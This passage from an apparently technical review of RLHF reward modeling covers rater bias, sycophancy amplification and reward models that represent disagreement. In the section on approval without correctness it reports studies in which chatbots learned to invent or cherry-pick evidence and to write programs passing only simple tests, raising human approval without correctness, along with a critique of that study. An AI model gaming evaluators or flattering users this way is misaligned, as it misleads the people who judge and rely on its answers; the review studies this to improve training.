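Raters who make the same mistake still agree with each other. Gao and colleagues give another example, a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so. Their experiments could not capture this problem because the gold model's scores were correct by definition.

For text, the best-documented biases are toward length, confidence and flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarizes evidence that raters disproportionately choose longer responses, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of human preference.

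In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how both people and reward models respond to five such features. They used GPT-4o to rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier with jargon, more flattering or vaguer, changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

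Across the five features, exaggeration had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions while the reward models favored them. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

The training data contained only mild versions of these preferences. When only one of two responses used a list, it was labeled the better response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Some of this could reflect real quality, since a list is often the clearest format. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turned these tendencies into general rules, which would explain why they favored jargon even where people did not.

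However, the reward models chose the list version about as often as people did, so comparing their choices with people's would show little error even if people overvalue lists.

Fine-tuning the models on examples that penalized each feature lowered their average rate of conflict with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their average scores on RewardBench barely changed, so the benchmark had not been measuring these biases. Fixing one bias can cause other problems. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, attempts to stop reward models from favoring length have lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled errors on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper argues that optimization then shifts to other features that also correlate with quality.

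#### How a slight preference for flattery grows

Optimization can turn a slight preference into a near-constant habit. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over a more truthful one 55% of the time. The matching reward margin is 0.2. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ ideally multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by

e^(margin / λ)

If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, it would give the agreeing one 55% of the time at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.05. Two raters would agree on such pairs only 50.5% of the time, so the data would look like pure noise. Raters can therefore share a bias when their agreement is very low as well as when it is very high.

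*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes this mechanism more generally. When some responses endorse the user's stance and others are true, training shifts the chatbot toward whichever kind raters favor on average. Raters who don't share the user's belief may still favor the agreeing answer because they find it kinder. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses.

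Public reward models sometimes favor a wrong answer when the user suggests it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this by adding a user's wrong suggestion to multiple-choice questions that reward models had scored correctly. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model then switched to the user's answer on 20% to 37% of these questions, depending on the test, and a 0.6-billion-parameter version switched on 34% to 60%. These rates measure how exploitable the models are, but not how much of the weakness came from raters.

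### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can raise people's approval without making answers more correct. One chatbot answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more when they judged correctly.

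| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for stories with the second reward model, and by 18.3 points for programs. The chatbots had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

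*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published by ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the story experiments. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward only how persuasive an argument sounded. When the critics reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer chatbot and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

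They reran only that one setting and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead. The story results are therefore best read as showing what happens when a reward model can't check the facts, and we can infer little about ordinary training from their size. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of its prompts, and nobody has rerun it with that fixed.

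The programming study provides a direct measure of shared bias that does not depend on whether the training was realistic. People's verdicts on programs correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their mistakes had been independent, the square-root rule used earlier for code readability would give a correlation with correctness of 0.79, so the raters must have been making many of the same mistakes.

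The likely reason is that the raters checked programs in the same way, with two or three simple tests each. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was fully correct. Some of the programs may have come from the chatbot trained to pass simple tests, which would exaggerate the gap. Developers could make the same comparison in any domain where they can find the right answer for a sample of outputs.

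### Four combinations of agreement and shared bias

Agreement and shared bias can vary independently. Suppose a rater's impression of a response is its quality plus an irrelevant style feature, and random noise also affects her choice between two responses. Noise accounts for either 10% or 70% of the variation in her comparisons, and style for either 5% or 80% of the variation in impressions. With unlimited data, a reward model would learn the impressions exactly. The fourth column shows the share of the possible quality gain that best-of-N selection would then achieve.

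| Agreement | Shared bias | Two raters agree | Quality gain achieved | What agreement warns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | 86% | 97% | Correctly suggests good labels, but gives no warning about unfamiliar outputs |
| High | Large | 86% | 45% | Nothing, and it gives false reassurance |
| Low | Small | 60% | 97% | Correctly warns that the model needs more data or gentler optimization |
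| Low | Large | 60% | 45% | Warns of noise but not of the bias |

The model understates the harm that biased raters can do because it assumes the style feature doesn't itself lower quality. If too much of that feature makes a response worse, as with length, quality can eventually fall.

When agreement is high and shared bias is small, the remaining danger is overoptimization, which Gao and colleagues measured with perfectly consistent labels. Developers can reduce it by collecting comparisons of the policy's new outputs and retraining the reward model on them. They can also penalize uncertain scores, as described later.

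Neither remedy removes a large shared bias. The same raters would judge the new outputs in the same way, and a reward model can make confident predictions that reflect a bias it learned from consistent labels. Detecting the bias takes a different kind of evidence, such as results from more thorough tests, source checks or reviews by experts who have more time.

When agreement is low and raters share little bias, the warning is useful and the remedy is mostly to collect more comparisons. The 97% assumes unlimited data, and noisy labels would lower it if data were limited. But more data does not resolve lasting differences between groups of raters.

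When raters also share a large bias, the usual remedies for low agreement, such as taking a majority vote among more raters, can make the labels more consistent but less correct. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring a confident wrong answer to a correct one, the majority of five raters will prefer the wrong answer 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 will prefer it 85% of the time.

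Working conditions could also cause such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under prolonged stress may come to favor certain emotional styles, and that agreement checks would miss the change because colleagues work under the same strain. They have not yet measured this.

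## Reward models that represent disagreement

A standard reward model gives each output a single score, so its only sign of disagreement is a small margin between two scores. This is ambiguous, because the margin should be near zero both when raters see no difference between two outputs and when half firmly prefer one and half firmly prefer the other. Disagreement-aware reward models also predict how much raters' judgements would vary. In published tests, this extra prediction adds little preference accuracy. It helps somewhat in finding outputs that divide people and in making training more cautious, but it can't be used to distinguish differences of opinion from careless ratings.

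### Divided pairs with confident margins

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and compared their margins on agreed and diverging pairs. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores had an average margin of 1.57 points on pairs with an agreed favorite, 0.86 on agreed ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs. On pairs where each response had a rater who strongly preferred it, the margin was 1.34, closer to the margin for agreed favorites than for ties.

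The researchers then tested whether small margins could identify the diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed one. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Training on every vote instead of the majority label did not help.

A score below 0.5 means that diverging pairs tended to have slightly larger margins than agreed ones. This could happen if the agreed pairs included many ties between similar responses, while the diverging pairs often contained one long answer and one short one. A model trained on every vote should in principle give an evenly split pair a margin near zero, but it has to predict the split from the text. With about 10,000 pairs, it may learn that longer answers usually win without learning which long answers people disagree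 about.

### Training on vote shares

The simplest change keeps the single score and replaces the majority label with the vote share *v*. The loss for a pair becomes

L = −v log σ(margin) − (1 − v) log(1 − σ(margin))

and is lowest when the predicted probability equals the vote share. Training on one randomly drawn vote at a time has the same goal. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that the two methods push the model equally on average, but that single votes add randomness, which grows with disagreement. If raters split 60–40 and the model predicts 50%, the vote share pushes the margin up by 0.1 every time. Single votes push it up by 0.5 six times in ten and down by 0.5 the other four.

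Training on vote shares instead of majority labels mainly improves calibration. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on each kind of label and tested them on human votes from the PPE benchmark. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual choice. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. With MultiPref as training data, majority labels gave 0.295 and vote shares gave 0.236. With HelpSteer3, the scores were 0.285 and 0.267, both worse than always predicting 50%.

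*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compared labels with two, three and five levels of preference and found that finer labels also made reward models more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Most datasets have only one vote per pair, so Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues estimated the split with a language model in *Beyond the Binary* (2024). They had Llama 3 judge each pair ten times and calculated the favorite's lead *m*, which is 1 for a unanimous result and 0 for a tie. The loss −log σ(margin − *m*) trains the model to give a larger margin when the simulated votes agree. For evaluation, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. For prompts with several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. On data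 unlike the training set, the correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.49, but that test had only 50 pairs. The correlations are with three people's guesses about other people's votes, so they don't show that the simulated votes match real ones.

ResponseRank, described earlier, uses agreement to order pairs by strength of preference, and it also keeps a single score per output. None of these methods can distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who are firmly divided.

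### A mean and a variance for each output

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a normal distribution. The model reads a prompt and an output and predicts a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. The probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded choice. It ignores ties and how strong the preference was.

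Zhang and colleagues use that missing information. In their version, the difference between two rewards has a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

The correlation ρ allows for raters who judge two similar responses alike. During training, ρ is the share of raters who called a tie times a tuned constant. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means "slightly better", and anything above 1.5 means "significantly better". The loss measures how far the resulting probabilities are from the raters' labels.

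The table shows the model's predictions when A's mean is one point above B's and ρ is zero. Both standard deviations are 0.5 in the narrow case and 2 in the wide case.

| Rater's label | Narrow spread | Wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 24% | 43% |
| A slightly better | 52% | 14% |
| Tie | 22% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 19% |

A standard reward model would give the same one-point margin in both cases. The wide spread predicts strong preferences on both sides, as in a divisive pair.

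Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 that predicts the probability of each of the five possible helpfulness ratings for a response. The classifier labels a response divisive if both the lowest and the highest rating are likely. The next table compares the methods on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, with detection measured by AUROC.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
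|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Standard, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model detected diverging pairs better than the standard one without losing accuracy. The rating classifier detected them best on HelpSteer2 but lost 2.4 points of accuracy. Neither detects them reliably. An AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one diverging pair and one agreed pair, the model correctly identifies the diverging one about 62% of the time.

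The comparison also favors the new models, because the researchers tuned the weight of the spread in their detection rule. The worst standard model, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron, scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Reversing its rule, so that a large margin counts as a sign of disagreement, would give 0.600, close to the new model's 0.615. A developer who has some pairs known to be diverging could therefore get much of the benefit from an ordinary reward model.

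Predicting disagreement is difficult outside preference data too. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), predicted variance correlated only weakly to moderately (about 0.3 to 0.45) with the variance of people's ratings on three datasets. Models that predicted the whole distribution of ratings often did better than models trained directly on the variance, which can overfit noise. This is consistent with the rating classifier's advantage. With only a few ratings per item, the observed variance is partly due to chance, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1.

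A classifier that detects disagreement only weakly can still help choose which prompts people should check. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs on WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores answers to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. For 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge favored compliance every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. A developer could remove such prompts from the test or decide on a policy for them.

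### Why comparisons leave the spread uncertain

Fang and colleagues argue that comparisons alone are not enough to learn both a mean and a variance. Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both standard deviations are 1. The formula gives A a 76% chance of winning. The chance is still 76% if the means are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 2. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes a prediction, so no amount of comparison data can determine their scale.

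This proof leaves the unit of measurement open, but a model can still learn that one output has twice the spread of another. The more serious problem is that preference datasets usually have two responses per prompt, and the vote on a pair is one number that depends on two means and two standard deviations. Even if every pair is compared, a prompt needs four responses before there are as many vote shares as unknowns. With fewer, the model must infer the rest by generalizing across prompts. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained this way learned means and spreads that were strongly correlated, so the spreads added little information beyond the means.

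Zhang and colleagues' labels already set a scale because the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 are fixed, so doubling all the means and standard deviations would change the predicted share of ties. This may partly explain why their loss worked better than the earlier one.

Fang and colleagues set the scale with two anchors, which are fixed thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good". If *q*₁ is the share of judgements that put a response above the lower threshold τ₁, and *q*₂ the share above the higher threshold τ₂, then

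s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals *q*₁ and *q*₂. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that 84% of judgements put above the lower one and 50% above the higher one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If 98% put it above the lower threshold, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 1.

Training minimizes the vote-share loss plus a second loss for predicting whether each response is below, between or above the thresholds. The table gives the accuracy of models with 3 billion parameters. The anchored model's labels came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model used as a judge.

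| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref: RewardBench | Trained on MultiPref: human votes | Trained on HelpSteer3: RewardBench | Trained on HelpSteer3: human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Standard, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

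The anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench by five to seven points over the same model without them. On human votes, the gain was about one point or less, and for MultiPref the standard model trained on vote shares did better.

These gains may come from the extra labels rather than from a better estimate of disagreement. The anchored model learned from a strong judge's score for every response, and the other models in the table did not. A fairer comparison would give a standard reward model the same labels. The labels also fit poorly with the theory, which assumes that they vary as raters' opinions do. Each label comes from dividing a single judge's score at two thresholds, so it puts the response in one class and contains no information about how people differ.

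### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution has one peak, so if half of raters love a response and half hate it, the distribution shows only a middling average and a wide spread. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from image generation that can produce a distribution of any shape. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. Guided by that list, a small second network starts with random noise and removes it in ten steps, leaving a set of scores. Repeating the noise removal 32 times, each from new noise, gives 32 sets of scores, which together represent the predicted distribution.

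The researchers add a known amount of noise to real ratings and train the network to predict that noise by minimizing the squared error. The main version learns from 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 qualities. A second version learns from comparisons, which contain no ratings, so the researchers give the chosen and rejected responses artificial scores one point apart and add the Bradley-Terry loss.

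The artificial scores make the second version's peaks hard to interpret. Raters might all agree that a mediocre response is better than a weak one and worse than a strong one. The mediocre response's artificial score would then be high in the first comparison and low in the second, so the model could learn two peaks even though the raters agreed.

The main version averaged 66.2% across six benchmark scores, compared with 62.3% for ArmoRM, a standard model with the same training data and base model. Most of the difference comes from one benchmark, and the average gain on the other five scores was two points. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which gives one score per response, averaged 76.9% with different training data, so better data can matter much more than the form of the output.

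Wang and colleagues also compared the model's predicted spread of ratings with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. On the 0–4 helpfulness scale, the predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

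The model predicted several peaks for 55.5% of responses whose human helpfulness ratings differed by two or more points, compared with 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one. About 43% of responses had a gap of two or more points, so a prediction of several peaks raises the chance of such a gap from 43% to 53%. Like the detection scores above, this is a real but weak signal. Each response also had only three to five human ratings, which can form two apparent clusters by chance.

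### Separate outputs for raters and groups

A predicted spread does not show who holds which view. If developers record who made each judgement, they can train a model to predict individual raters' choices. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review two main designs. In one, a shared network reads the text and each rater has an output layer of her own. In the other, the model learns a short list of numbers for each rater and combines it with the text. Both minimize

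L = Σ_i Σ_j ℓ(y_ij, p_j(x_i))

where *y_ij* is rater *j*'s label for item *i*, *p_j* is the model's prediction for that rater, and ℓ is the ordinary loss for one label. The second design works better with thousands of raters who have each judged only a few items, because it doesn't need a separate layer for each of them.

Personalization offers the largest potential gain in accuracy. In the divided population described earlier, knowing each rater's group would raise the accuracy ceiling from 59.8% to 99%. The real gain depends on how much of the disagreement is lasting and whether the model has enough judgements from each user. Using a person's demographic group in place of their own judgements is risky. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which demographic attributes didn't consistently explain differences in labeling on less socially charged tasks.

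In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) represent disagreement without needing raters' identities. They train a small set of reward models and weight them so that the weighted share of models favoring each response matches the share of raters who prefer it. Each new model learns from the errors left by the earlier ones. If 75% of raters prefer A, a single model that chooses A has a squared error of 0.25², or 0.0625, while four equally weighted models have zero error if three of them choose A.

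On four datasets, sets of only two to four reward models had lower error than any single model could achieve by picking one winner per pair. That limit is easy to beat, since a standard reward model trained on vote shares can also predict, for example, a 75% chance that a rater prefers answer A. But a chatbot optimized against that model would still learn to give A almost every time. With several reward models, developers can train several chatbots, then show users a range of answers or let each user choose.

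The models in such a set need not correspond to real groups of people, because many different populations could produce the same votes. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to match the vote shares. They don't report accuracy, because the method doesn't try to predict a single majority choice.

### Penalizing a wide spread

Developers can also use the spread to make optimization more cautious, by lowering the reward for outputs on which it is wide. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from an imagined opponent who makes the rewards worse but pays a cost for departing from the predicted distribution. The cautious reward is

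r_cautious = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where β sets the opponent's cost. In their simplest version, it is also the weight of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. For a normal distribution, this becomes μ − s²/(2β). As β grows, the cautious reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest possible reward. Two older rules, averaging several reward models and taking the lowest of their scores, are therefore the two extremes of the same formula.

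The normal version can penalize a response far too heavily when β is small. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of a reward of 2 and a 20% chance of −2, for a mean of 1.2.

| β | Exact cautious reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation is far below the worst reward the response could have. Hahami and colleagues note this failure but still recommend the approximation as the default, because a handful of reward models are too few to determine the shape of a distribution.

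They also warn that the penalty is useful only if the spread reflects the reward model's uncertainty, which is different from disagreement among raters. A model can confidently predict that people will split evenly over a joke, and it can be badly wrong about an unfamiliar output that every rater would reject. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measured the model's uncertainty by training ten reward models under identical conditions. Their scores for the same response, on a scale from 1 to 20, typically had a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this was a constant offset between models, which doesn't affect choices between responses. The variance in the margin between two responses averaged 2.37 for chat and only 0.09 for reasoning.

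Penalizing disagreement among raters can change which answers a chatbot learns to give. Suppose 60% of people would rate one answer 5 and 40% would rate it 2, while everyone would rate another answer 3. The first answer has the higher mean, 3.8, but with β = 1 the formula for normally distributed rewards (mean minus β/2 times the variance) lowers its score to 2.72. The chatbot would therefore learn to give the second answer, which may be appropriate for dangerous requests but not for fiction.

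The evidence for the penalty is clearest when a response could be harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their models on Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution instead of the mean. When scored by the mean, the model that predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring by the bottom 1% reduced this to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. For the model that predicts a mean and variance, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3% and helpfulness accuracy from 68.4% to 66.4%. A standard model's rate was 25.1%, so predicting a distribution reduced harmful choices only when the scoring rule also used its spread. The researchers tested how the models scored fixed responses and did not use them to train a chatbot.

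Other studies did optimize against such models. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learned a mean and a spread for rewards from ordinary comparisons and subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. The chatbot's win rate peaked around step 600 and then declined with a standard reward model, but it rose for longer and reached a higher peak with the penalty.

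It is unclear why this penalty worked. Sun and colleagues define uncertainty as the overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other recent responses. If two distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap is 1 when their means are equal and 0.14 when their means are four points apart. A response with an unusually high score therefore gets a small penalty unless its spread is also wide, even though exploitation produces unusually high scores.

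Fang and colleagues trained a small chatbot against reward models learned from MultiPref and scored it with a separate, stronger reward model. The chatbot's quality soon fell with the majority-label model and with the mean-and-variance model that had no anchors, so predicting a variance was not enough to prevent exploitation. Quality remained stable with the anchored models. In best-of-N selection with an anchored model, scoring responses by a lower quantile of the predicted distribution worked better than using the mean. Because the scoring model was also a reward model, any bias it shared with the anchored models would have raised their scores.

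For the diffusion model, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved best-of-N selection by less than 0.2 percentage points on answers with a known solution and by at most 0.4 on another benchmark. Abstaining on the most uncertain 30% of cases helped more, raising accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.8 points on the first benchmark and by 4.6 to 7.3 on the second. A standard reward model could also abstain when its margins are small, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the predicted spread is a better guide to when to abstain.

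### Opinion or carelessness

All these models learn from the spread in the labels, which careless raters also widen. Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy and irrational choices as "hidden context", along with differences in values and instructions. Their model does respond to real differences. The share of variation in reward that it could explain from the outputs was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed, though random errors would also have lowered the share.

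Sun and colleagues reversed a growing fraction of the training labels at random. The model's predicted uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as reversed labels became the majority. The researchers present this as a success because the labels had become less predictable. But a developer who read the output as a measure of public opinion would wrongly conclude that people had become more divided.

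How much this matters depends on how common careless labels are. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should keep genuine variation and remove errors such as misread instructions. It attributes fewer than 25% of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to pure annotation error. However, that figure seems to come from Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, where "errors" are mistakes in the chatbot's responses, so it does not estimate how often raters make mistakes. In Abercrombie and colleagues' repeat test, about three-quarters of the disagreement did not last, although some of it would have come from items where the choice was close.

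Carelessness does the most harm when it varies with the output. Suppose every attentive rater prefers A in two pairs, but raters slip 5% of the time on a short, easy pair and 30% of the time on a long technical one. The recorded votes are 95–5 and 70–30, so the model learns to predict more disagreement about long technical answers. A penalty on spread would then steer the chatbot away from them, even though attentive raters agree about their quality.

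Filtering before training can help if raters' identities are available. *NUTMEG*, described earlier, reduces the influence of careless raters without discarding a minority's consistent labels, and its output can train any of the models above. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) takes a simpler approach when training a reward model for one culture. It gives less weight to a label when a global reward model strongly favors the other response, on the assumption that large conflicts are more often errors. This would also reduce the influence of the culture's most distinctive preferences, which are the reason for training a separate model.

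Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again would be a more direct check, but none of these experiments included that step. If people usually repeat their choices on pairs that the model marks as divisive, separate reward models may be worth training, but if they often switch, the developer would do better to collect more votes.
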